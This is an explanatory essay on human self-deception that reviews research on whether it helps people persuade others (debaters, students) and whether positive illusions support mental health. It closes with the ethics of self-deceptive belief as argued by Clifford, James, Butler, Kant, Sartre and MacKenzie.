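### Persuading people about other things

If the hypothesis is right, it should apply to beliefs about more than one's own talents. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, gave people a case to argue to others and measured how they handled information and how persuasive they were. The participants gathered information that favoured their case, and their own beliefs shifted towards it.

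They are like Betty, the campaign worker who looked for good news about her candidate. But someone who has collected mostly favourable information also has more favourable things to say, and could be more persuasive for that reason even if she privately discounted all of it. To show that the belief itself helps, researchers would have to give believers and doubters the same material.

Debating competitions offer a test with skilled persuaders who care about winning. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion and give it fifteen minutes to prepare. In one debate, the motion was to regret the European Union's freedom of movement. Just before it began, the debaters estimated the chance that more than 35% of Britons surveyed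 in 2018 thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, did their country more harm than good.

At the start of the tournament, the two sides had the same beliefs on average. After fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion rated facts that supported it as 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 6 points more confident that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. An hour of listening to the other side did not clearly shrink either gap, and most of the gap over facts remained the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either.

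On average, the debaters' biases were about a fifth as large as those in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easily swayed. More experienced debaters were about half as biased as the others about facts, but no less biased about which side would win.

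It is much less clear whether the bias helped them. Debaters whose beliefs already favored their side before they knew which side they would argue got slightly higher marks from the judges, but the link was only marginally significant. These debaters also hadn't deceived themselves into agreeing with the case, and they may have known more about it.

The debaters also differ from Nadia in that everyone in the room knew chance had decided which side each speaker was on, so nobody took a speech as a sign of what the speaker thought. The debaters had no lie to conceal, yet they came to believe their own side. A simpler explanation is that they had just spent fifteen minutes thinking of reasons for it. On average they listed almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs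 and 44% of the effect on confidence. Conlon similarly found that people who had discussed their successes didn't allow for how easily successes then came to mind.

### Students judging one another

In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) looked for the effect among 73 first-year students at two London universities. Nearly all of the students had known nobody in their tutorial group three weeks earlier. After their first tutorial, they privately predicted the grade that they and each other member of their group would get on the next assignment, and how everyone would rank. Each exactly correct prediction earned £1.

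Lamba and Nityananda found that classmates tended to overestimate students who overestimated themselves. The correlation was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks. They measured overestimation by subtracting the grade a student actually got from both the student's own prediction and the classmates' predictions. An unlucky mark would therefore make a student look overrated by herself and by her classmates at once, so they controlled for the actual grade.

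Six weeks later the correlations were 0.40 and 0.47. If overconfidence only fooled strangers, they should have fallen.

But nobody had changed the students' confidence at random. A student who speaks fluently and has read widely might expect a good mark, and so might everyone who has heard her. If she then writes a poor essay, she and her classmates have made the same mistake from the same evidence, and she hasn't fooled anyone. This would also explain why the correlation lasted, since she would still be fluent in week six.

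It is also doubtful that the study measured self-deception. Lamba and Nityananda used the word for any gap between the grade a student predicted for herself and the grade she got. These students had been at university for only a few weeks and had little basis for their predictions. In the first round, actual grades had almost no correlation with students' predictions for themselves (0.03) or for their classmates (−0.01). Most of the errors could have come from honest guesses. The sample was also small and 85% female, though the students' sex made no difference to the result.

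### Whether a liar would do as well

People spot lies only slightly better than chance in laboratory experiments. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser, among others, takes this as a reason to doubt Trivers's hypothesis, because a liar whom nobody catches has little to gain from believing his own story. Defenders answer that lies are unusually hard to detect in the laboratory. Trivers points out that strangers, unlike a wife or a colleague, don't know how a person normally behaves. This is a fair reply, but it makes the hypothesis mainly about deceiving people who know us well, and the best experiments all involve strangers.

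Ryan McKay and Drazen Prelec object that a person could do equally well by saying whatever suits him without caring whether it is true. He need not feel nervous, and unlike a self-deceiver, he keeps an accurate view of the world. The Munich experiment suggests that most people can't manage this. Every contestant could claim a 100% chance without penalty, yet those with real confidence still did better. Some people may bluff well enough not to need self-deception, but that is no reason for everyone else to do without it.

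McKay, Danica Mijović-Prelec and Prelec raise a different problem in *Protesting too much*, a commentary on the 2011 article. They say that von Hippel and Trivers neglect whether listeners find self-deceivers credible. Some self-deceivers repeat their claims ritually but don't seem to live by them. The doctoral student who threw her sherry, for example, had not convinced her friend. McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also cite data suggesting that people find strong self-deceivers less trustworthy than weak ones.

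Van Leeuwen argues in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* that self-deceivers are often the only ones deceived. Ellen is unlikely to fool her teacher, who has seen her marks. Don can persuade himself that the referees blundered, but this won't persuade the journal. A defender can reply that the habit may help on average even if it often fails. Schwardmann and van der Weele expect overconfidence to be most common where ability is hard to measure and success depends on persuasion, as in job interviews, finance, law and politics. Finding it just as common where everyone can check the facts would count against their view.

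Funkhouser also objects to von Hippel and Trivers's account of how self-deception works. They suppose that a self-deceiver consciously believes something false while keeping the truth in unconscious memories or attitudes. Funkhouser replies that the hidden truth could produce giveaway signs of its own. Holding only the false belief would be simpler and safer. This seems a good objection to their account of the mechanism, but not to the claim that false confidence persuades. Someone like Don, who on Mele's account has no hidden true belief, would be the ideal persuader.

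### Whether it evolved for this

Self-deception could help people win jobs today without having evolved to help them persuade anyone, just as reading is useful even though writing is far too recent for the human brain to have evolved for it. A salesman, for example, might learn from experience that he sells more when he believes in the product. Self-deception could also have evolved because it helped our ancestors deceive their neighbours, yet be of little use today to someone whose employer can look up his exam results.

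Van Leeuwen argues that the capacity for self-deception is a "spandrel", a feature that organisms have only as a by-product of other features. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word from architecture, where it means the roughly triangular space left between adjacent arches. Van Leeuwen finds it ironic that the traits behind self-deception are rational. One example, from Mele's account of Don, is the tendency to guard hardest against the mistakes one minds most, which is usually sensible.

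Lopez and Fuxjager (2011) reply to him in *Self-deception's adaptive value*, arguing that self-deception gives people a better opinion of themselves, which improves their chances of surviving and having children. For the second step they rely on the "winner effect", in which an individual who has won a contest becomes more likely to win the next one. But a winner has good evidence of its strength and a self-deceiver doesn't, which weakens the comparison. Even if the comparison holds, it supports the view that self-deception is useful, and a useful trait could still have begun as a by-product. It also doesn't favour Trivers in particular, since confidence might help a person win more contests without deceiving anybody else.

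Funkhouser agrees that the mental machinery that lets wishes influence beliefs did not evolve for self-deception, but he thinks that some kinds of self-deception may still be adaptive. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber start from persuasion, as Trivers does, but they think that human reasoning evolved to produce arguments that convince others, and that people sometimes convince themselves as a side effect. The debaters fit this view better than Trivers's, because they had to produce arguments but weren't hiding any lies. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, Mercier also doubts that overconfidence helps people in the end, because it may backfire.

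Van Leeuwen also complains that Trivers applies "self-deception" to so many things that they may not share a mechanism that evolution could have shaped. A footballer's overconfidence, for instance, may have little in common with a gambling addict's excuses.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by varying the audience. If self-deception evolved to hide the signs of lying, people should deceive themselves more before meeting someone face to face than before writing to them, and more still if they know the person is good at spotting liars. The Munich contestants didn't know about the interviewers' tutorial, so they had no reason to prepare for it. The prospect of persuading someone in person raised confidence by 0.31 standard deviations in Munich, compared with 0.11 for the written task in Soldà and colleagues' experiment. The difference is in the direction Trivers would expect, but the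 experiments also differed in their participants, tests and measures of confidence.

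## Whether positive illusions are good for mental health

A flattering belief may make a person happier even if it persuades nobody else. Psychologists long assumed that healthy people see themselves accurately. In 1958, Marie Jahoda reviewed theories of mental health and found that most counted contact with reality as a crucial part of it. In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) argued instead that most healthy people think somewhat too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. They called these errors "positive illusions" and thought they help people to be happy, care about others and work productively.

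Positive illusions need not involve self-deception, since people can think too well of themselves without resisting any evidence. Taylor and Brown also distinguish positive illusions from denial. They say that a patient typically knows when her cancer is advancing, but is more hopeful than her condition warrants.

### The evidence in 1988

Taylor and Brown relied heavily on surveys like Svenson's to show that people overrate themselves, arguing that most people can't be better than average. Benoît and Dubra's later work undermines that argument, but Taylor and Brown had other evidence. In one study, students did a group task and then rated themselves higher on traits such as warmth and friendliness than observers rated them. In gambling experiments, people thought they had more control over dice they threw themselves. Most people also think they are less likely than their peers to fall ill,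 have a car accident or become a victim of crime.

The evidence that these illusions do any good was weaker. Happy people tend to think highly of themselves and be optimistic, but Taylor and Brown acknowledged that most of this evidence was correlational. Some of their argument was also indirect. For example, people in a good mood are more willing to help others, so illusions that improve people's mood should make them more helpful.

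One experiment came closer to showing cause and effect. The researchers had people succeed or fail at a task, and led some to attribute the result to themselves and others to attribute it to the task. People felt better when they took credit for success or blamed the task for failure. This shows that a flattering explanation can improve someone's mood during a laboratory session, but not that it benefits them over the following year.

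Taylor and Brown also cited a questionnaire by Sackeim and Gur, who ran the voice experiments. It includes questions such as "Do you ever feel guilty?" and counts denying such common feelings as a sign of self-deception. People who score high on it report less depression. But people who won't admit to guilt on one questionnaire may not admit to sadness on another, so self-deceivers could be just as unhappy as everyone else.

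The idea of positive illusions grew out of Taylor's research with cancer patients. Many women with breast cancer believed that they could personally prevent it from coming back, even when a recurrence was likely, and those who believed this had adjusted better to their illness. Here too, the belief might help a woman cope, or coping well might make it easier to believe.

If people have so many illusions, we might expect them to run into trouble more often. Taylor and Brown argue that they don't partly because friends soften their criticism and people forget much of what they do hear. Taylor and Brown also suggest, without direct evidence, that people keep "pockets of incompetence". For example, a man might cheerfully admit that he is hopeless at tennis, stop playing, and still think well of himself in general.

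### Colvin and Block's objections

Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, examined Taylor and Brown's logic and evidence, along with more recent studies, and concluded that the thesis remained unproven. They doubted that all the supposed illusions were false, since students at elite universities, for example, may be right to think they are better than most people. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, replied that getting into a good university is no reason to think oneself kinder or more sincere. They added that students also rate themselves above others at their own university, and that patients rate themselves above others with the same disease.

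Colvin and Block also thought the evidence about control was mixed. Taylor and Brown answered that they had in mind people who exaggerate the control they do have, and that they had never recommended believing in control where none exists. People with chronic illnesses often stop expecting to control the disease and focus instead on their symptoms and daily life. Those who feel in control of these things tend to be better adjusted.

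Critics also complained that Taylor and Brown relied too much on laboratory studies of college students. They agreed that such evidence was limited and pointed to a 1992 study of men at risk of AIDS. Men who knew they had HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than men who knew they didn't have it, so at least some of the infected men must have been too hopeful. The more optimistic men were less fatalistic and took better care of their health. However, some may have been optimistic because they had few symptoms, so the study doesn't show that the best-adjusted men were the most mistaken.

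Taylor and Brown stressed that they defended only moderate illusions. Three studies that Colvin and Block had cited against them, including one about ex-smokers' confidence that they could recover from a lapse, found that moderate illusions went with better adjustment but extreme ones did not. Baumeister (1989) had already proposed an "optimal margin of illusion", in which a person sees things as only slightly better than they are and so enjoys the belief without acting on a serious mistake. This is plausible, but the thesis is hard to test unless someone says in advance how much illusion is moderate, because defenders can otherwise say that any harmful illusion was too large.

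Taylor and Brown also argued that accuracy can't be essential to mental health, because most people have illusions and most people are healthy. If they are right about how common illusions are, this is a good argument against the traditional view. But it doesn't show that illusions make people healthy, because most people could be healthy and also share a habit that doesn't affect their health.

In a one-page rejoinder, *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, Block and Colvin (1994) said that the two interpretations could not be reconciled and asked readers to judge for themselves. Later studies also disagreed. *Overly Positive Self-Evaluations and Personality* (Colvin, Block and Funder, 1995) compared people's descriptions of themselves with ratings by trained examiners or friends, and found that people who overrated themselves were worse adjusted. Taylor and her colleagues (2003)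 used several measures of overrating and several judges of mental health, and found that people who overrated themselves had better mental health and made a better impression on others.

### Two people who both rate themselves 7

Much of the confusion comes from how researchers measure overrating. Suppose four people rate their reasoning ability from 1 to 10 and then take a test that gives their true score on the same scale. Suppose also that their happiness depends only on how highly they rate themselves:

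| | Self-rating | True score | Self-rating minus true score | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Tom | 7 | 4 | +3 | 7 |
| Uma | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Victor | 4 | 7 | −3 | 4 |

Researchers who subtract true scores from self-ratings can mix up the effect of having a high opinion of oneself with the effect of that opinion being too high. Suppose Tom, who overrates himself, scores 7 for happiness, two people who rate themselves accurately average 5.5, and Victor, who underrates himself, scores 4. A researcher could conclude that overrating oneself makes people happy, but Tom is no happier than Rosa, one of the two accurate people, who thinks as well of herself as he does of himself.

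Comparing only people with the same true score can't separate the effect of overrating oneself from the effect of thinking well of oneself. Tom is happier than Uma, who has the same true score, but he both thinks better of himself than she does and overrates himself. To find out whether overrating adds anything, we have to compare him with Rosa, who rates herself as highly as he does but accurately.

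Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, in *Enhanced versus simply positive*, developed a statistical test that makes this distinction. In simplified form, it estimates

H = b₀ + b₁ × S + b₂ × R

where H is happiness, S is the self-rating and R is the true score. If overrating makes people happier, b₁ should be positive and b₂ negative, because among people with the same self-rating, those with lower scores should be happier. In the table, b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0, so overrating has no effect of its own.

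*Why condition-based regression analysis (CRA) is indeed a valid test of self-enhancement* (Humberg et al., 2018) defends the method against critics. With any method, though, researchers face the problem that ability may affect happiness directly. For example, Rosa's reasoning may get her a better job than Tom's, which could hide a benefit he gets from overrating himself. The gap between a person's self-rating and true score is calculated from those two numbers, so they alone can't separate an effect of the gap from an effect of ability.

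The comparison between Tom and Uma still matters to anyone wondering whether to correct Tom. If he learns the truth, he will rate himself 4 and be like Uma rather than Rosa. If a high opinion of oneself really causes happiness, he will then be less happy. So Tom could benefit from his mistaken belief, even though an equally high opinion would have made him just as happy if it were true.

### Testing the rival theories together

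*Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?* (Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, 2019) compared six hypotheses using five studies with 2,823 people: that a high opinion of oneself is good, that it is bad, that overrating oneself is good, that overrating oneself is bad, that accuracy is best, and that slight overrating is best. The studies looked at reasoning and vocabulary, because tests can measure these, and at six indicators of how well people were doing personally and socially.

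For most indicators of mental health, the best predictor was how highly people rated themselves. Overrating had an additional effect in some cases. The evidence generally went against both the idea that accuracy is best and Baumeister's idea that a slight illusion is best. It seems that Taylor and Brown were right to doubt that people need an accurate view of themselves, but gave illusions too much credit for the benefits of thinking well of oneself.

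That conclusion may not extend beyond intellectual abilities. Vocabulary is easier to score than kindness or a patient's control over her illness. Humberg and colleagues also didn't change how people saw themselves, so they can't tell whether thinking well of oneself makes people better adjusted or being better adjusted makes people think well of themselves.

The Varsity's *Self insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019) reports a similar result from Joyce He and Stéphane Côté of the University of Toronto. They tested five theories, including the views that accuracy is best and that a certain amount of illusion is best, and their results did not support the existing theories.

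### Happy, but not always liked

Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, pooled 299 samples with a total of 126,916 people. They looked separately at whether people who overrate themselves feel well and whether others think well of them:

| | Correlation with overrating oneself |
|---|---|
| Well-being, by people's own reports | 0.18 |
| Well-being, as judged by others | 0.12 |
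| Overall impression on strangers | 0.11 |
| Overall impression on people who know them | −0.04 |

The last figure is not statistically different from zero. The correlation of 0.18 is modest and accounts for about 3% of the variation in well-being, but it was similar in the United States (0.18) and East Asia (0.23). It was no higher among people facing illness or other hardship (0.16), although Taylor and Brown had expected illusions to help them especially.

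In ten studies that followed people over time, those who overrated themselves were later better adjusted, even after the researchers accounted for how well adjusted they had been at the start. This makes it more likely that overrating oneself helps. But other studies have found that happy people come to overrate themselves more, so the effect may run in both directions.

Others' impressions also depended on which traits people overrated. People who overrated their competence or assertiveness struck others as more capable and dominant (0.21) but less warm and trustworthy (−0.10). Those who overrated their warmth or morality struck others as warmer (0.12). The two positive links fit von Hippel and Trivers's idea that self-deception helps people convince others. The negative link may reflect arrogance more than mistaken self-ratings, since many studies measured overrating with a narcissism questionnaire.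 In three studies that compared self-ratings with an outside standard, that link was close to zero.

Dufner and colleagues also found a likely reason for some of the earlier contradictions. Suppose Lena and Marcus both rate their leadership at 6. Lena's friends like her, so they rate her leadership at 8 and say she is well adjusted. Marcus's friends like him less, so they rate his leadership at 4 and say he is badly adjusted. If we subtract the friends' ratings from the self-ratings, Marcus overrates himself by 2 and Lena underrates herself by 2. Overrating then appears to go with poor adjustment, but this may only reflect that Lena's friends like her more than Marcus's friends like him.

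Three studies that used this method found a correlation of −0.17 between overrating oneself and well-being. The 0.12 in the table comes from 29 studies that did not use it. Colvin's 1995 studies are open to the same objection, because they measured overrating by comparing people's self-descriptions with other people's ratings of them.

But Dufner and colleagues' own figures may be too high. Replication Index, a blog that scrutinises psychological research, objects that most of the studies used self-ratings for both overrating and well-being. Someone who ticks the favourable answer about her talents may do so about her happiness too. Judgments by mental health experts are less open to this objection, and in six studies that used them the correlation was 0.25. In another 25 studies, which compared self-ratings with test scores or other people's ratings, it was 0.20, so real ability probably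 doesn't explain the result. But even these studies don't show that Tom is better off than Rosa, because they don't separate the effect of overrating himself from that of just thinking well of himself.

The meta-analysis didn't cover productive work, the other benefit that Taylor and Brown claimed. *Self-Enhancement and the Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Yasin, Fierst and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which people told to exaggerate their creativity did better at a creative task, such as listing uses for ordinary objects. But in another study, students who overrated their academic ability lost motivation and became less engaged with their studies over time. A temporary boost in confidence might help someone with a short task without helping them get through a degree.

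### Whether depressed people see more clearly

Taylor and Brown's most striking evidence was that mildly depressed people seemed to lack the usual illusions. This idea, known as depressive realism, goes back to experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979 in a paper subtitled *Sadder but wiser?*. Students repeatedly chose whether to press a button and then saw whether a green light came on. Afterwards, they estimated how much control they had over the light, from 0 to 100%.

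The students' true control was the difference between how often the light came on when they pressed the button and how often it came on when they didn't. A student had 50% control if the light came on 75% of the time when she pressed and 25% of the time when she didn't, and no control if it came on 75% of the time either way. When students with few symptoms of depression had no control, they tended to think they had some if the light came on often or won them money. When they did have control but the light cost them money, they underestimated it. Students with more symptoms were fairly accurate throughout.

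The depressed students may not have understood themselves better. In 2005, Rachel Msetfi and colleagues found that depressed and non-depressed people differed only when there were long pauses between trials, and suggested that depressed people take less account of the pauses. Suppose a student presses a button 20 times and sees 15 lights, then holds back 20 times and also sees 15 lights. She has no control, because the light comes on 75% of the time either way. But if she also counts 20 pauses as times when she didn't press and no light came on, the light seems to come on only 15 of the 40 times she didn't press, or 37.5%. Pressing then seems to give her 37.5% control. A student who ignores the pauses will get the right answer, but it may be because she paid less attention to her surroundings.

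In 2012, Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies of depressive realism. On average, both depressed and non-depressed people were too positive, though depressed people were slightly less so, by 0.07 standard deviations. The gap was even smaller in studies that had an objective standard of accuracy.

Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the button task in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022) with nearly 250 online workers and 134 students. They registered their plans in advance and also tested whether people overestimated their performance. They found no evidence that people with more symptoms of depression judged their control or performance more accurately.

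By 1994, Taylor and Brown had agreed that the evidence for depressive realism was equivocal. They said their thesis didn't depend on it, because they were concerned with whether healthy people have illusions, not whether depressed people lack them. Dev and colleagues' result is still awkward for them. If exaggerating one's control protects people from depression, those who exaggerated it more should have had fewer symptoms, but they didn't. Taylor and Brown could reasonably reply that people care much less about controlling a light on a screen than about controlling an illness.

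## Clifford's shipowner: when self-deception is wrong

A flattering belief can make someone happier and still be wrong to hold, especially if the mistake harms other people. In *The Ethics of Belief*, the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that was never very well built and has often needed repairs. People have told him it may be unsafe, which makes him unhappy because an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms. He trusts Providence to look after families who are leaving home for a better life, and he dismisses his suspicions about builders and contractors as ungenerous. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

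Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity doesn't excuse him, because he came to his belief by stifling his doubts and "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound and made this voyage and many others safely. He thinks the owner would be just as guilty and would merely not have been found out.

This is only partly right. If nobody drowns, the owner can't be guilty of anybody's death. But suppose his evidence gave the ship a one in ten chance of sinking with 300 people aboard. He exposed them to the same danger, an average of 30 deaths, and for the same reason, whether or not the ship arrived. He therefore deserves the same blame for that choice.

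The owner's belief about his ship also protects his opinion of himself. He watches the ship leave with "benevolent wishes" for the emigrants, so he presumably thinks of himself as a decent man who wouldn't risk their lives to save money. If he had taken his doubts seriously, he would have had to pay for the overhaul or give up that opinion.

### Danger, neglect and bad habits

Clifford blames the owner for endangering his passengers, for failing to inquire and for indulging a habit of believing what suits him. These wrongs don't always go together. If the owner had paid for a careful survey that missed the rotten timbers, the passengers would have been in the same danger, but he would have done his duty. If he had talked himself into trusting a ship that never left harbour, he would have neglected to inquire without endangering anyone.

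Clifford gives a good reason to criticise the shipowner's belief as well as the voyage, at least when there is something important to investigate. One could object that only sending the ship out was wrong, and that the owner could believe what he liked as long as he had her inspected. Clifford agrees that even a man who is certain of his ship should have her inspected, but he thinks someone who is already convinced, or wants to be, can't investigate fairly. Such an owner might hire the cheapest surveyor and dismiss a bad report as fussy.

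Clifford goes much further and concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Since many beliefs endanger nobody, he has to rely on the damage to our habits. Each time we believe something for a bad reason, he argues, we become worse at doubting and at weighing evidence. He compares this to a theft that does the victim no harm but still makes the thief dishonest. The damage also spreads, because the friends of a man who prefers comforting stories will learn to tell them to him.

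According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*, Clifford presented the essay to the Metaphysical Society in 1876 and published a version the next year, to sharp criticism. The Spectator complained in January 1877 that he was hardly justified in using the shipowner to illustrate the wickedness of credulity. The example is convenient for Clifford because readers may condemn the owner because of the drowned families and the insurance money. Those readers could consistently excuse a comforting belief that hurts nobody.

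Clifford offers no evidence for his factual claim that one bad belief damages a person's judgment in general. The philosopher Mike Martin replies that many cases of self-deception seem isolated and relatively harmless, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*. The debating study gives Martin a little support, because years of arguing for assigned sides had not made the experienced debaters more biased about the facts, though people with poor judgment may have given up debating. Clifford could still be right about someone who believes whatever he likes on every subject.

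### James's reply

The philosopher and psychologist William James answered Clifford twenty years later in *The Will to Believe*. He points out that believing truths and avoiding errors are different aims. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but misses a great many truths. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. We can't determine from evidence how much to mind being wrong, so James thinks Clifford's rule also rests on a feeling, the fear of being fooled.

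James thinks our feelings may decide a question only if evidence can't decide it and the choice is "living", "forced" and "momentous". A choice is living if both answers strike the person as real possibilities. It is forced if there is no way to avoid choosing. Taking an umbrella or leaving it behind is not a forced choice, for example, because you can stay at home. A choice is momentous if a lot depends on it and the chance won't come again, as with an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. James mainly wants to defend religious faith. He agrees with Clifford that we should wait for evidence when we lose nothing by waiting, as in most of science. He also rejects a schoolboy's definition of faith as believing something you know isn't true.

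James therefore can't excuse the shipowner. A great deal depended on whether the ship was safe, but a surveyor could have found out. Most flattering self-beliefs fail James's test for the same reason. Ellen can look at her quiz results, and Don can read the referees' comments again.

James has a separate argument for beliefs that help make themselves true. If you assume that a new acquaintance likes you, you will be friendlier and he will be more likely to like you. A few robbers can hold up a whole train because each passenger expects that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone joins him. If the passengers trusted one another to resist, they would all do so. James thinks it would be absurd to forbid such beliefs until there is evidence for them.

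This argument covers some flattering self-beliefs. Suppose a man who is about to give a speech has a 40% chance of doing well if he expects to fail and a 70% chance if he expects to succeed. The belief that he will probably do well becomes correct once he holds it. Van Leeuwen says we should call such beliefs self-fulfilling, not illusions. But if the speaker is 95% confident, he overrates his chance by 25 points. James could defend the extra confidence only if the speaker needed it to reach 70%. Confidence also can't change past results, such as the quizzes Ellen has already failed, though it might help her with the next one.

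Clifford could reply that the speaker doesn't need the belief. He says it is often our duty to act on a probability before we have enough evidence to believe, partly because acting brings more evidence. The speaker could walk on stage without having decided whether he will do well. James measures belief by willingness to act, so he would see less of a difference between acting and believing, and some of their disagreement is about what believing is. But they would still disagree about a speaker who can't get on stage without feeling surer than his evidence allows.

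### The singer who harmed nobody

A case in which self-deception does almost no harm to others can help show whether it is wrong apart from that harm. MacKenzie's *Self-Deception as a Moral Failure* uses the case of Florence Foster Jenkins, a New York socialite who thought she was an accomplished soprano but sang badly out of tune. She gave private recitals from the 1920s to the 1940s and finally a concert at Carnegie Hall, where the audience roared with laughter. She was a good pianist and had no trouble judging other singers, but she surrounded herself with flatterers and put her terrible reviews down to jealousy.

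The clergyman Joseph Butler objected to self-deception in his 1726 sermon *Upon Self-Deceit*. He discusses the biblical King David, who slept with another man's wife and then had the man killed. The prophet Nathan told David about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David angrily said that the rich man deserved to die, and Nathan answered, "Thou art the man." David could judge the crime well as long as he thought someone else had committed it.

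Butler thinks that ordinary wickedness mostly affects people's passions, while self-deception affects their judgment too. An employer who knows that he bullies his staff may feel guilty and stop. If he has persuaded himself that he is strict but fair, he sees no reason to feel guilty. Butler therefore says that if people are going to be wicked, it is better that they act from ordinary passions than from self-deception. He expects self-deception mainly where a duty has no exact limits. For example, it is harder to say where strictness becomes oppression than to say what murder is.

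Butler's argument applies well to people who remember having been more generous than they were, but hardly to Jenkins, whose conscience can work normally while she is wrong about her voice. It gives us more reason to worry about people who overrate their honesty than about people who overrate their singing. Butler notices that some people are biased only about a favourite pursuit and judge everything else well, even when their own interests are involved.

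Immanuel Kant condemned self-deception as an inner lie. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that the natural purpose of speech is to communicate the truth, and that a liar wrongs himself by using himself as a mere "speaking machine". He also feared that untruthfulness spreads from person to person, and that self-deception lets people pass off selfish motives as a sense of duty. If Jenkins told herself that she sang beautifully while knowing that she didn't, Kant would say she had done wrong even though nobody suffered. But on Mele's account of self-deception, she may never have told herself anything she thought was false, so she may never have lied to herself. Kant's worry about motives could still apply, because she might also have been wrong about why she sang, thinking it was only for the love of music when she wanted applause too.

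Jean-Paul Sartre is concerned with authenticity, which requires people to accept that they are free and responsible for their choices. He describes a woman whose companion takes her hand. Leaving it there would be flirting, and pulling it away would spoil the mood. She talks about lofty subjects instead and doesn't notice that her hand is still in his. Sartre accuses her of "bad faith" because she avoids admitting that she has a choice to make. Jenkins would be in bad faith if she said that she had been born to sing and could do nothing else. But someone can freely choose to sing, take full responsibility for it and still be wrong about how it sounds.

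The philosophers Marcia Baron and Stephen Darwall are more concerned with autonomy, the ability to govern oneself by reason. Baron points out that self-deceived people make decisions with inadequate information. This does apply to Jenkins. When she decided to sing at Carnegie Hall, she thought she would be giving a serious concert, and she might have refused if she had known that people were coming to laugh. The people who made fun of her took away some of her control over her own life, and her self-deception made it easier for them.

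Baron and Darwall also worry that self-deception weakens people's ability to judge. Baron thinks it gradually damages the way they form beliefs. Darwall, as Van Leeuwen explains, has in mind moral theories like Kant's, on which right actions come from someone who can judge fairly. On such a theory, self-deception threatens the ability that makes a person moral at all. But Jenkins could still judge other singers after decades of misjudging herself, which is a problem for this worry as well as for Clifford's claim about habits.

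Julie Kirsch answers the autonomy argument by arguing that some people care more about being happy than about knowing the truth. If such a person deliberately deceives herself, she may be exercising her autonomy. This is a reasonable answer for the few people who plan their self-deception, like the atheist who sets out to acquire a belief in God. It is less convincing for Jenkins, who as far as we know never considered whether she cared more about being happy or knowing the truth.

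### Respecting one's own values

MacKenzie thinks Jenkins wronged herself by failing to respect something she cared about. The argument starts from the idea that we deceive ourselves about things we value, not about just anything we want. MacKenzie wants to watch both *The Great British Bake Off* and the art film *Last Year at Marienbad*, and wants to watch *Bake Off* more, but the self-deception is about *Marienbad*. After putting the film off for over five years, MacKenzie still believes the time to watch it will come soon, because being someone who appreciates art films matters in a way that watching *Bake Off* doesn't.

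MacKenzie next argues that valuing something commits us to treating it properly. If a man says he cares about the environment while proudly supporting the illegal destruction of rainforests, we will suspect that he is lying or confused. Self-deception makes this commitment harder to keep. Jenkins loved opera, but because she overrated her voice, she chose arias that were far too difficult and turned them into comedy. Even if her performances had gone well, MacKenzie would still find something missing, because Jenkins's self-deception shielded her from disappointment. Valuing an activity includes wanting to know how well one is doing at it, and being open to disappointment as well as joy.

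So far this shows only that Jenkins was irrational. To show that she did something morally wrong, MacKenzie starts from how we should treat other people's projects. If a friend has built her life around tap dancing, we shouldn't dismiss or ridicule her dancing without good reason, because she is able to decide for herself how to live. MacKenzie argues that we owe our own decisions the same respect, and that Jenkins didn't respect hers.

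A beginner at comedy seems to be a counterexample, because she may need to overrate herself to get on stage. MacKenzie suggests that if her confidence makes the performance go well, her belief may have been true and reasonable, in which case she wasn't self-deceived. If she is terrible whatever she believes, her self-deception has made her an unfunny comedian, which is exactly what she didn't want to be. She may later be glad she started, but she could still wish she had been both realistic and brave.

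MacKenzie's argument explains better than the others why most of us would hate to be in Jenkins's position. It is less clear that Jenkins did anything immoral. MacKenzie assumes that people have duties to themselves, which some philosophers deny. Even if we have such duties, it matters what else Jenkins could have done. Perhaps no amount of training would have made her a good singer. She could then have served opera better as a patron, but if she most valued singing it herself, she might have learned the truth and been unable to do anything about it. MacKenzie accepts that stronger moral reasons can outweigh the duty to avoid self-deception. A mild duty of this kind seems believable, as long as we don't judge Jenkins as harshly as the shipowner.

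### In defence of some self-deception

Martin proposes that self-deception is wrong in proportion to the wrongdoing it leads to or supports. By that standard, the shipowner did something terrible and Jenkins did little or nothing wrong. He also describes a "vital lie" tradition, whose members think self-deception can protect people from truths that would make life unbearable.

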